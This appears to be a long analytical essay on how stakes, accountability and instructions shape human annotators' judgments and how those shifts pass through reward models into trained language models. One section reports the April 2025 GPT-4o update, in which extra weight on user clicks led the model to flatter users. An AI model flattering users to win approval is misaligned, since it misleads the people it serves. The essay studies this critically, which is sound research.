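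Relevance to a search is fairly objective, and the workers had to point to something on the page. An annotator who thinks the cautious reply about ibuprofen is "much better" rather than "slightly better" has no sentence to copy that would settle the matter, so she can only argue for her choice. If the form puts her choice before her reasons, she is in the same position as the people who gave their opinions before writing down their thoughts, whose thinking became more one-sided. Having her write what each reply gets right and wrong before she chooses would be closer to the version that made people self-critical.

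Developers may also be tempted to use annotators' reasons to discard unusual answers. McDonnell and colleagues raised accuracy from 92 to 96 percent by dropping judgments whose supporting passages were unlike anyone else's. This works when good judges all find the same passage. On a question about harm, it would remove annotators who noticed something the others missed, along with those who weren't paying attention.

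### Radiologists at work and in the laboratory

Radiologists have to answer for the mammograms they read in the clinic. If they miss a cancer, the woman may die, and colleagues and lawyers may examine the decision. The same radiologists often read mammograms in laboratory studies, where their judgments don't affect patients. Doctors usually find out later which women had cancer, so researchers can check the accuracy of both sets of judgments.

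In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. One would expect this if real responsibility makes experts more careful.

It may not be the reason, however, because the radiologists in that study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*. They ran a comparison in Australia that gave readers the same information in both settings. Ten expert readers each reread 200 examinations they had previously judged in the clinic, and their overall performance was, if anything, better in the test. Agreement between a reader's clinical and test decisions was about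 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. When five other experts read one set twice under identical test conditions, their two readings agreed at 0.77. Most of the difference between clinical and test decisions was therefore the usual inconsistency between an expert's repeated readings.

The improvement in the test is doubtful too. Up to half the cancers in each set were ones the reader had missed in the clinic, a much larger share than in ordinary work. A reader who looks again at cancers she missed will probably catch some of them even if she is no more attentive than before.

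Real consequences might also change how readily radiologists call women back for more tests. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (2017), Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues gave 83 American radiologists sets of about 110 old mammograms. The radiologists caught 72 to 83 percent of the cancers, almost exactly the share that doctors had caught in the clinic. But they cleared 62 to 69 percent of the healthy women, compared with 47 to 62 percent in the clinic. Fear of missing a cancer could explain this difference, because it would lead doctors in the clinic to call back more healthy women.

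The choice of mammograms would also explain the difference. In their everyday work, the same radiologists cleared 91 percent of healthy women, so the test sets must have contained an unusual number of women whom a doctor had called back unnecessarily. Anyone rereading those women's mammograms would probably call back fewer of them. Other radiologists had also made most of the original decisions.

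Miglioretti and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the test showed who was good at the job, and it did so only moderately at best. In the sets with few, hard-to-spot cancers, radiologists who caught more of them in the test also tended to catch more at work, with a correlation of 0.46. In the sets with twice as many cancers, the correlation was close to zero. Similarly, a qualifying quiz full of obvious faults may not help developers much in choosing annotators who will notice the rare, subtle one in a long day of labeling.

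### When the annotator knows what the reviewer wants

Labeling projects hold annotators accountable mostly by comparing their answers with someone else's. Coyne lists the usual checks as agreement with other annotators and with "gold" labels written by the designers, and asks whether too many unexpected answers should get an annotator removed. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, required annotators to pass a quiz on stories that experts had already marked. The researchers then checked each annotator's agreement with the others after every batch. They threw out the work of those who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 responses.

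Researchers use similar checks for questions about values. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes sets of 50 samples, 10 of which had been given a verdict of "inappropriate" before the annotators saw them. The researchers considered a language's labels satisfactory if its native speakers gave that verdict on more than 95 percent of these samples. If annotators don't know which samples these are, the check can't easily change how they judge, but researchers still use it to decide whose judgments to trust. That choice can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from a collection of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6 percent of prompts, because the remaining annotators were also stricter.

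Annotators who do know what the reviewer wants are like the people who expected to talk to a liberal or a conservative. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions predict that they will conform. If the reviewer has twice corrected an annotator for overlooking a missing warning, she will probably mark the cautious ibuprofen reply "much better" the third time, whatever she thinks of it. As with pay for agreement, her labels would become more consistent but reveal less about her own opinion.

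This prediction comes from experiments on political opinions and advertising. The recent labeling projects describe how they checked their annotators, but not whether the checks changed anyone's answers. Conformity could be weaker in labeling, because an annotator working through hundreds of pairs may not stop to imagine what the reviewer would say. The people in the 1989 experiment moved towards their partner's views only after thinking about each issue for five minutes. Conformity could also be stronger, because an annotator risks her job rather than an awkward conversation.

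A related problem is that annotators may settle a disagreement through discussion without either thinking again about the reply. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts whose labels will serve as the standard for an AI judge first label a trial batch full of difficult cases, then try to reconcile their differences. A neutral expert settles any deadlock so that the result doesn't depend on who argues longer. Trying out the guideline on hard cases should expose places where people read it differently. But by the time two experts meet, each has taken a position and knows the other's, so one may stick to their label and the other give way. The developer can at least keep the labels they gave before they talked.

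People can be accountable for their judgments without a known answer key. Writing about intelligence analysts, the National Academies note that an organization can choose whether the people who question an analyst have known or unknown views, and whether they ask about the analyst's reasoning or the accuracy of the conclusion. A labeling project has the same choices. It could tell annotators before they start that a reviewer picked at random from people with differing opinions will sometimes ask how they weighed the two replies but won't score their verdict. To find out how much its current checks encourage conformity, the project could give half its annotators such a reviewer and the other half one whose corrections they have already seen. If the second group's labels moved towards those corrections even on pairs where the guidelines leave the answer open, those annotators would be learning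 the reviewer's taste.

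## Which judgment a model should learn from

Suppose a project finds that annotators who know a reviewer's taste mark the cautious reply about ibuprofen "much better" more often than equally competent annotators who don't. The project can't decide which set of labels to train on from that difference alone. Gold and colleagues made the same point about real and imagined choices. The right set depends partly on what the developer wants the model to do.

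### Marking facts and applying rules

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found a difference of this kind between two ways of asking what looks like the same question. They invented four codes like those that schools, landlords and websites enforce. An item broke a code if it had any of three features.

| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations when labelers marked only facts (percentage points) |
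|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | Shows a lot of skin; has text or images; includes short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 |
| School meals | High in sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 |
| Comments on a forum | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Under 8 |

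The researchers recruited 3,373 people on Mechanical Turk. For each code they gathered 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people judged every item in each version of the task. In the factual version, labelers saw no rule and only said whether each feature was present. The researchers then counted a violation if the labeler had marked any feature. In the other version, labelers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer.

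The factual labels implied more violations under all four codes, even though the two versions should logically give the same result, since calling a dog large is enough to exclude it. Labelers seem to have given borderline items the benefit of the doubt when they had to say that a rule had been broken.

The gap was much clearer for the meal code than for the comment code. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately, 37.8 percent of the meals got reliably different verdicts in the two versions, but only 3.5 percent of the comments did. Such a test can flag up to 5 percent of items by chance, so the evidence is weakest for comments, the items most like a chatbot's replies.

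The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating the verdicts of people who had read the rule as correct. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted more false violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For comments, switching from factual labels to the other set improved accuracy by about 5.5 percent, while switching to a larger model improved it by about 2 percent, though results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

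"Less accurate" here means worse at predicting what people say when they apply the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues chose that standard because they wanted to automate the judgments people actually reach. A school that bans nuts because of allergies would want its rule read literally, so it would consider giving the benefit of the doubt an error.

### Why the labels differed

Balagopalan said the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens", as Zewe reports in *Study*, an article for MIT News. The paper suggests that people may see the two kinds of mistake as having different consequences. Wrongly reporting a violation may get someone into trouble, while wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes a picture. If so, the labelers were lenient in much the same way as the managers and jurors who softened their verdicts.

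The results only partly fit that explanation. The codes were fictional, so nobody stood to lose anything in either version. The gaps were also larger for meals and dogs than for clothing and comments, although a false accusation seems more hurtful when it is aimed at a person.

Careless answers could account for some of the gap. If a labeler wrongly marks each feature 5 percent of the time, she will mark at least one of the three on about 14 percent of items that have none. A labeler who gives a single verdict has only one chance to err. People who had read the rule also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which counts against this explanation. But they had just said whether the item broke the rule, and someone who has said no is unlikely to then list reasons for a yes.

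The team ruled out some other explanations. The difference remained when they told the factual labelers what the judgment was about, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space. In checks on part of the data, asking about the features before the verdict had no detectable effect, and neither did asking about "compliance" instead of violation. Concern for consequences therefore remains one of several possible causes.

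### What people do, say and teach

A similar problem arises when people judge differently depending on the stakes. A developer could train a model on what people do when their choices have consequences, on the principles they state when their answers have none, or on what they try to teach an AI.

Economists generally trust people's choices more than their statements, because choices have consequences that statements often lack. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two as ways of instructing an AI agent. They had 267 Americans make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given a person's choices, another was given her instructions, and each predicted her next 13 choices. The copy with the choices was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the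 copy with the instructions. Giving the model only two of a person's past choices worked as well as giving it her instructions.

Participants had a financial stake in their instructions as well as their choices, since writing good instructions could earn them more. They mostly seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang also scored both copies against later choices, which assumes that behavior is the right target. A model that followed the instruction "be more careful than I usually am" would have lost points.

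Behavior can also reflect temptation or fear. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a media platform that can observe only how much people use it. Some changes that increase use make people happier, while others keep them watching things they get little from, and the platform can't tell which has happened.

Paying people does not solve the problem. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) used real payments to measure how American college students valued TikTok. Users wanted an average of $55 to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept it. But they would pay an average of $24 to have all the participating students at their university, themselves included, give it up. The most common reason they gave for still using it was fear of missing out.

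The students put a positive value on everyone having map apps, so they were not simply hostile to phones. The sample may have been unusual, though, since only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the experiment. Both dollar figures can be true, because a student may lose a lot by leaving alone and still wish the app did not exist. A company could correctly infer from her daily use that she doesn't want to leave, but it would be mistaken to treat that use as approval, because she isn't glad to be there.

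Stated principles have the opposite weakness. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that they tend to reflect ideals, intentions or what is socially desirable. In FeldmanHall's electric shock study, for example, people who only imagined the task said they would give up far more money than people in the real task did.

Still, people may mean what they say but fail to act on it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. With real money at stake, participants wanted a rule like this to choose for them about 85 percent of the time. They accepted reversed versions of the rules only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not agreeing to everything. When they then chose between lotteries, they often broke the rules they had endorsed. After the researchers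 pointed out a conflict, participants changed their choice in 47 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 percent. In over a third of cases, they kept both.

A person who corrects her own choice in this way gives a good reason to prefer her principle to her behavior. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and found the pattern for only two of the six rules: the rule about A, B and C, and the rule that removing an option nobody chose should not change which of the rest a person prefers. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the latter rule, with smaller effects.

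Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regarded breaking the other four rules as a mistake. These included the rule that Gneezy's Kenyan students broke more often when the stakes were high. People may not have understood the more complicated rules, or may have cared less about following them. A developer therefore can't assume that someone would still endorse a stated principle after seeing what it implies.

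When people know they are teaching an AI, their judgments may be closer to what they endorse. Treiman's participants gave up a little money to refuse unfair offers when they thought an AI was learning from them. Someone deciding how a system should behave may well set aside her own convenience, but she may also be deciding how other people's tools should behave.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), 76 percent of 182 Americans said it would be more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Other respondents divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. The car that would sacrifice its passenger to save ten people typically got 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

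If these respondents were training a car, they might sincerely teach it to sacrifice its passenger and then buy one that would not. They would benefit as pedestrians while other people took the risk as passengers. But their answers about buying were as hypothetical as their answers about morality, and in 2015 hardly anyone had had to decide whether to buy such a car.

### Facts, tastes and shared rules

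Which of these judgments makes the best target depends on the task.

Whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure does not depend on anyone's behavior, principles or ideals. Labels are only evidence about facts like this, so for factual accuracy the developer should use whichever setting produces the fewest errors on cases that a pharmacist has checked. That favors anything that makes annotators look up the drugs, and it favors asking about the facts separately from the verdict. Leniency and the wish to teach are less likely to distort answers to "Does the reply mention blood pressure?" than answers to "Is this reply acceptable?"

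Separating questions of fact from questions of policy works less well for words like "large" or "harmful", which sound factual but require the annotator to choose a threshold. A pharmacist's expertise can't settle where that threshold should be, and a developer who treats the answer as a fact has let the annotators set policy without telling them they were doing so.

The user's own choices are usually the best guide to personal taste, such as how long or formal a reply should be. If a user likes short emails, an annotator's belief that people ought to write longer ones shouldn't count. Feedback meant to teach the model is the worst source here, because the person giving it doesn't have to use the resulting replies. Even an annotator's honest report of her own taste is only weak evidence of a stranger's.

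But the developer still has to find out whether the user is happy with what she chose. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking of posts. Ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts that were hostile to political opponents, compared with showing the newest posts first. Users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement ranking selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger in the posts they saw, but it may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

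A chatbot that learns from clicks could make the same mistake with flattery. A choice the user makes again after living with the result is a better sign of her taste. A developer could ask her a week later whether she wants to keep the style she picked, and give that answer more weight than the original click.

A rule that binds everyone is a different case, because each person's choice may depend on how the rule would affect her. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried to remove that influence in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. The veil of ignorance is John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own position, which Klockmann's team also cited.

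The five experiments had 2,508 participants, who harvested trees in a computer game for a bonus. Some positions in the game were much more productive than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those already doing well. In four of the experiments, people who did not know their own position were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. This happened even when they knew the other players were computer programs.

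The researchers then assigned new positions and asked participants to choose again. In one experiment, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now do better under the other rule. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known. The gap is not surprising, since many in the informed group had probably chosen the rule because they were badly off. That is a reason for developers to hide people's positions, since judgments from people who know what they stand to gain will partly reflect their interests.

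Hiding positions does not make every choice stable. When people had chosen to collect the most trees and then found themselves badly off, only about 30 percent kept that choice, whether or not they had known their position when they chose. Hiding positions had no clear effect when the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them.

The best target for a shared rule is therefore a principle that people choose before they know how it will affect them and still accept once they do. A developer setting a rule for millions of users also needs to ask people whether everyone should have to follow it, because people can think an act is right without wanting it required. Most of Bonnefon's respondents thought it moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger, but they did not want a law requiring it. Even when the car would save ten lives, average agreement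 with such a law was between 33 and 46 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Matching the setting to the use

One reply is that no setting is neutral. People who mark features without seeing a rule are answering a different question, so their answers are not a purer version of the verdict. On this view, a developer should collect labels in the setting where the model will work instead of looking for the true judgment. Speaking of models trained to detect violations, Balagopalan told Zewe, "It is important to match the training context to the deployment context."

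This is good advice for a model with a single use. If a forum wants software to remove the comments its moderators would remove, it should show labelers the forum's rule and ask whether each comment breaks it.

The advice is harder to follow when the real setting has faults. People who ask about ibuprofen late at night may be tired and in pain. A developer might want annotators to know what these users know and care what happens to them, but nobody would want the annotators to be tired and in pain too. The developer has to decide which features of the setting *ought* to influence the answer, and the goal of matching the real setting doesn't settle that. Balagopalan and colleagues themselves go beyond matching when they recommend collecting verdicts under idealized conditions that reduce bias, rather than copying past decisions.

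The choice is harder for a general assistant, because the same model may check a fact, word an email and refuse a dangerous request within an hour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that annotators mostly judge how good a reply is as an example of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions, and that a reward model trained on these judgments is unlikely to work well in other contexts. The paper proposes training assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching any individual's preferences. Such an assistant would, for example, respect a user's values and not pretend to know which option is best when she faces a hard choice. This gives annotators a clearer role, but they still have to judge what a good assistant would do, and those judgments could also change with the stakes.

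Even in a perfectly matched setting, people may not give the same answer every time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some pairs over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random.

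A person's later answer might be better because she has had time to reflect, or worse because she is bored and has started taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow only the changes that come from reflection, but we can't tell from the choices alone why an answer changed. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people both of their answers and asked which one they stood by. Doing this would help in some cases, but people in that experiment often kept both answers.

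Developers can at least disclose what they asked labelers. Balagopalan and colleagues want them to publish the wording that labelers saw and the uses the labels suit. An outsider could then notice, for example, that a company had asked labelers whether replies contained harmful advice but was using their answers to decide which replies to block.

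## How a change in raters' judgments would reach the trained model

The usual method of turning annotators' judgments into rewards is more sensitive to some changes in the labels than to others. If a notice about consequences only makes annotators judge more carefully, the trained model may rank answers much as it would have otherwise, but if the notice leads them to put more weight on how cautious an answer is, the model may prefer different answers.

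### From labels to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Liu and colleagues describe a version that allows for differences in how reliable annotators are. Each reply has a reward, *r*, and the chance that an annotator chooses reply A over reply B is

e^(*b* × *r*(A)) ÷ [e^(*b* × *r*(A)) + e^(*b* × *r*(B))],

where e is about 2.718 and *b* measures how closely her choices follow the rewards. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(*b* × *r*(A)) leaves only the gap between the two rewards:

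1 ÷ [1 + e^(−*b* × (*r*(A) − *r*(B)))].

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It gives 50 percent when the rewards are equal. It also gives 50 percent when *b* is 0, whatever the rewards are, because the annotator is then choosing at random.

Suppose annotators like the friendly tone of reply A about ibuprofen, and A's reward is 1 point higher than that of the cautious reply B. If *b* is 1, they choose A 73 percent of the time. If stakes make them more attentive and *b* rises to 2, they choose A 88 percent of the time. They still prefer A, but they choose it more reliably.

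A higher *b* accounts only for fewer careless slips. An annotator who looks up the drugs and finds that A leaves out a real risk now gives A a lower reward. If B's reward is now higher than A's, paying more attention will make her choose B more reliably.

Developers often leave *b* out of the formula, which fixes it at 1. A reward model fitted this way would treat the 88 percent as a gap of 2 points. Comparisons alone can't show whether annotators have become more careful or now like A twice as much, because *b* and the gap appear only as a product. If care doubles *b* everywhere, every fitted gap doubles and the ranking of replies stays the same. But Liu and colleagues point out that an annotator may be reliable on some types of prompt and much less reliable on others. If stakes lead annotators to check short answers but they still skim long ones, the fitted gaps between short answers will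 widen and the rest won't. Training will then more strongly reward whatever makes a short answer good.

Leniency has no effect on a comparison if it benefits both replies equally. Adding the same amount, *L*, to both rewards gives

(*r*(A) + *L*) − (*r*(B) + *L*) = *r*(A) − *r*(B),

so annotators still choose A 73 percent of the time. Verdicts on a single reply have no second reply to cancel the change. Suppose a reply's apparent risk is exactly at the point where annotators are equally likely to call it safe or unsafe. If they become lenient and raise that point by 0.5 on the same logistic scale, only 38 percent will call the reply unsafe. A developer who uses such verdicts to block replies would let more of them through.

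Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale, as the marketplace ratings did. If one reply deserves a 6 out of 7 and another a 7, a lenient annotator who wants to add a point to each can only give both a 7, which erases the difference between them. So leniency reliably cancels out only when annotators compare the replies directly and are equally lenient toward both.

A change in what annotators value can reverse a preference. Suppose B is one unit more cautious than A, and annotators who know that patients will use the model give each unit of caution an extra 1.5 points. A's lead over B falls from 1 point to −0.5, and annotators choose A 38 percent of the time. Collecting more labels won't restore the old preference, because with enough labels the share favoring A will settle at 38 percent. A majority vote makes the change look larger. If three annotators judge independently, A wins the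 vote about 82 percent of the time with the old weights and about 32 percent with the new ones.

### From rewards to the model's answers

Liu and colleagues also give the ideal result of training the language model on these rewards. Each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(*r* ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the results are scaled to add up to 1.

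The table shows how often a hypothetical model would write A after training, for three sets of labels and three strengths of penalty. The model starts out equally likely to write A or B and never writes anything else.

| What changed in the labels | Annotators choosing A | Model writes A, λ = 1 | Model writes A, λ = 0.5 | Model writes A, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or equal leniency | 73% | 73% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
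| *b* doubles | 88% | 88% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Extra weight of 1.5 on caution | 38% | 38% | 27% | Under 1% |

When λ is 1, the model writes A as often as annotators chose it. With a weaker penalty, it writes the more popular reply almost every time, so a moderate change in the annotators' majority can change the model's behavior almost completely. The table shows that doubling *b* has the same effect as halving the penalty. A developer could undo a uniform rise in care by strengthening the penalty, but no adjustment to the penalty would undo the new weight on caution. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, starts from the same formulas, so these changes would affect it in the same way.

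Stakes might change only some of the labels. If a fraction *f* of the labels come from people whose preference has moved by δ, the overall preference moves by *f* × δ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through this arithmetic in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* for annotators who judge differently because their work distresses them. They present this effect as a hypothesis, without evidence that it has happened in any particular model, but the arithmetic applies equally to a shift caused by stakes.

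In one of their examples, the preference in a fifth of the labels moves by 15 percentage points, so the overall preference moves by 3 points, from 50 to 53 percent. This increases the reward gap between the two replies by about 0.12. With a penalty of 0.1, that increase multiplies the odds of the favored reply by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A model that had written the two replies equally often would then write the favored one 77 percent of the time.

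Real training never quite reaches the ideal result, and a real model chooses among a vast number of possible replies, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect needs to be measured. A shift in how raters judge a single pair of replies would matter little. The shift would have to recur across many pairs, as it might if raters became more cautious about every medical question.

### What raters know about the use of their labels

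Whether existing labels already reflect such a shift depends partly on how raters thought their labels would be used. Published instructions mostly explain how to judge and give little information about what the judgments are for. *Aya Model* (2024) describes an open multilingual model, and its instructions for rating pairs of answers call picking the better one an "exciting task". They explain when to choose "Both good", "Both bad" or "Incomprehensible prompt", but not what the choices are for. Wang and colleagues' published guidelines likewise list the steps for judging two responses "from different AI models".

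In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), the researchers told annotators only that they were judging answers in the context of voice assistants like Siri and Alexa. Some annotators found this too open-ended, so the researchers gave them a list of criteria they could use. The list described what makes a good spoken answer but not what influence their judgments would have.

Companies do publish general statements about how they use raters' judgments. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3 that data workers select preferred outputs to train models to match those preferences. Outside platforms manage these workers, so an annotator may get her instructions from a company other than the one building the model.

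News reports suggest that some annotators know very little about how their work will be used. One worker hired by the contractor GlobalLogic to rate answers for Google told *The Guardian*, "We had no idea where it was going," according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Her managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client" and didn't tell her the purpose of the project.

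Others know which product they are improving. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked instructions for some of the hundreds of contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and criticize several possible replies. Sometimes they also see a summary of the user's previous requests, which can include where the user lives. Most annotators have to imagine a user, but these contractors are judging replies to a real person, though they don't know the person's name. That person has presumably already received an answer, so the ratings can only help later users.

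Knowing that their labels will train a model can also make raters think about consequences the developer did not mean to bring to mind. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* interviewed four freelance journalists who had helped train AI models. Khaleda Khan, who spent six months training xAI's chatbot Grok, remembered wondering, "Am I helping make something that will replace me?" None of the four described changing a label for this reason. But telling a writer that her labels will train the next model could make her think about her own career as well as the model's users.

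Losing work is often the consequence annotators feel most directly. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often put satisfying the client ahead of giving their honest view, because they fear losing money. These annotators' judgments have stakes for them even if they know nothing about the model.

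Users are probably less aware than annotators. Someone who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users don't know people read their chats. Some of the prompts asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. Researchers also have to guess how users' feedback is used. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, but can only "presume" that the choice will help train a reward model.

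A typical set of labels probably includes judgments from raters who thought they were shaping a product, raters who were mainly trying to keep their jobs, and raters who didn't think about what their judgments would affect. Developers seldom record which raters were in which group, so they usually can't compare the groups later.

### How users' clicks helped to change GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest public case of casual feedback affecting a widely used model. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong. OpenAI said there that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

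In its longer account a few days later, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, including accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

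Giving users' clicks more weight in the reward can make a model learn to flatter, even if every user and annotator judges exactly as before. Suppose an honest reply gets 1 point more than a flattering one from the main signal, but 2 points less from clicks. If clicks make up 10 percent of the total reward, the honest reply leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If they make up 40 percent, it trails by 0.2 points, and the model learns to flatter.

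Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company had no test specifically for flattery. It sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The OpenAI case shows that clicks that take almost no effort can help change what hundreds of millions of people read, and that users can approve of a model that its developer, on reflection, considers harmful. It does not show that people judge badly when nothing depends on their answer. OpenAI did not compare the same users with and without consequences, and neither of its accounts covers what users thought a click would do. Users also had some stake in their judgments, because the replies answered their own questions.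 Someone who enjoys being flattered and clicks thumbs-up may be reporting her preference accurately.

Unlike the users, the expert testers were helping to decide on a launch, so their opinions had consequences. They were also experienced, spent a long time with the model and knew OpenAI's written standards for its behavior. Any of these differences could explain why some of them noticed a problem.

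The preference for agreement also appears outside casual clicks. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined existing collections of human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. If people choose these responses because they enjoy hearing them at the time, telling them that their clicks matter might not change their choices. Asking for their judgments later, as OpenAI planned to do in some form, might work better.

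Since then, OpenAI's contractors have worked on the same fault more directly by training ChatGPT to be less flattering, according to documents that Cox saw. If a contractor with that instruction rates flattering replies lower, she may only be following the guide.

### What a consistency check can miss

Developers who worry about unreliable labels often check whether annotators give the same answer twice, and the answers can differ widely. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harmfulness but rated a reworded version 0. In PRISM, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the very similar exchanges they rated.

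To see whether inconsistency affects the final verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the harmful prompts in PluriHarms into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

the variance of her ratings within the theme ÷ the variance expected in a random set of her ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator rated prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts chosen at random. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of a stable opinion. Annotators with lower ratios tended to give higher harm ratings, with a strong correlation of −0.65. When the researchers used this ratio to filter out the less consistent annotators, 18.6 percent of majority verdicts flipped.

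Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small projects in which five annotators judge each prompt and a rating of 50 divides harmful from harmless. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. With so few annotators per prompt, some verdicts near the dividing line would probably change whichever people were left out. The simulation did not include a random half for comparison, so it is uncertain how many of the changes inconsistency caused.

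The ratio may also penalize good judgment. A single theme, such as self-injury, can include both a worried parent's question and a request for instructions. An annotator who rates the first 10 and the second 95 will have high variance within the theme, while one who rates everything in it 90 will have low variance. The second would look more consistent and stricter, but she might only be paying less attention to the differences between prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by this measure produces better reward models.

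Repeating identical items avoids that problem and is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repetition would expose annotators who click at random, but it would miss a stable shift caused by stakes. An annotator who becomes stricter after reading that patients will use the model will probably be just as strict when the same reply appears again.

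The Bradley-Terry model shows how misleading the check could be. If an annotator chooses A with probability *p* each time, and her two answers are independent, the chance that they match is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

When she chooses A 73 percent of the time, as she did originally, her answers match 61 percent of the time. If *b* doubles, she chooses A 88 percent of the time and her answers match 79 percent of the time, so the check correctly shows that she has become more reliable. If *b* instead stays the same but she gives caution an extra weight of 3, the gap becomes −2, she chooses B 88 percent of the time, and her answers again match 79 percent of the time. The check therefore gives the same result whether she has become more reliable or has switched from mostly choosing A to mostly choosing B.

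Agreement between annotators follows the same formula, so it has the same weakness if the notice affects everyone alike. To detect a shift caused by stakes, researchers have to compare people who were told different things about the consequences.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning annotators to three groups and giving them all the same pairs of replies. The first group would receive only instructions for comparing the replies. The second would also learn that their labels will train an AI model that stays in the laboratory. The third would receive the same instructions, but would learn that their labels will train a model that other people will use, and would read a short description of those people.

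The researchers would have to keep these promises by training a model on the second group's labels and releasing one trained on the third group's. A company could release its model to a small share of its users, and a university could put a modest chatbot on its own advice pages. The first group's instructions would need a neutral passage of the same length, so that extra reading alone couldn't explain a difference. Pay, deadlines and checks should be the same for every group.

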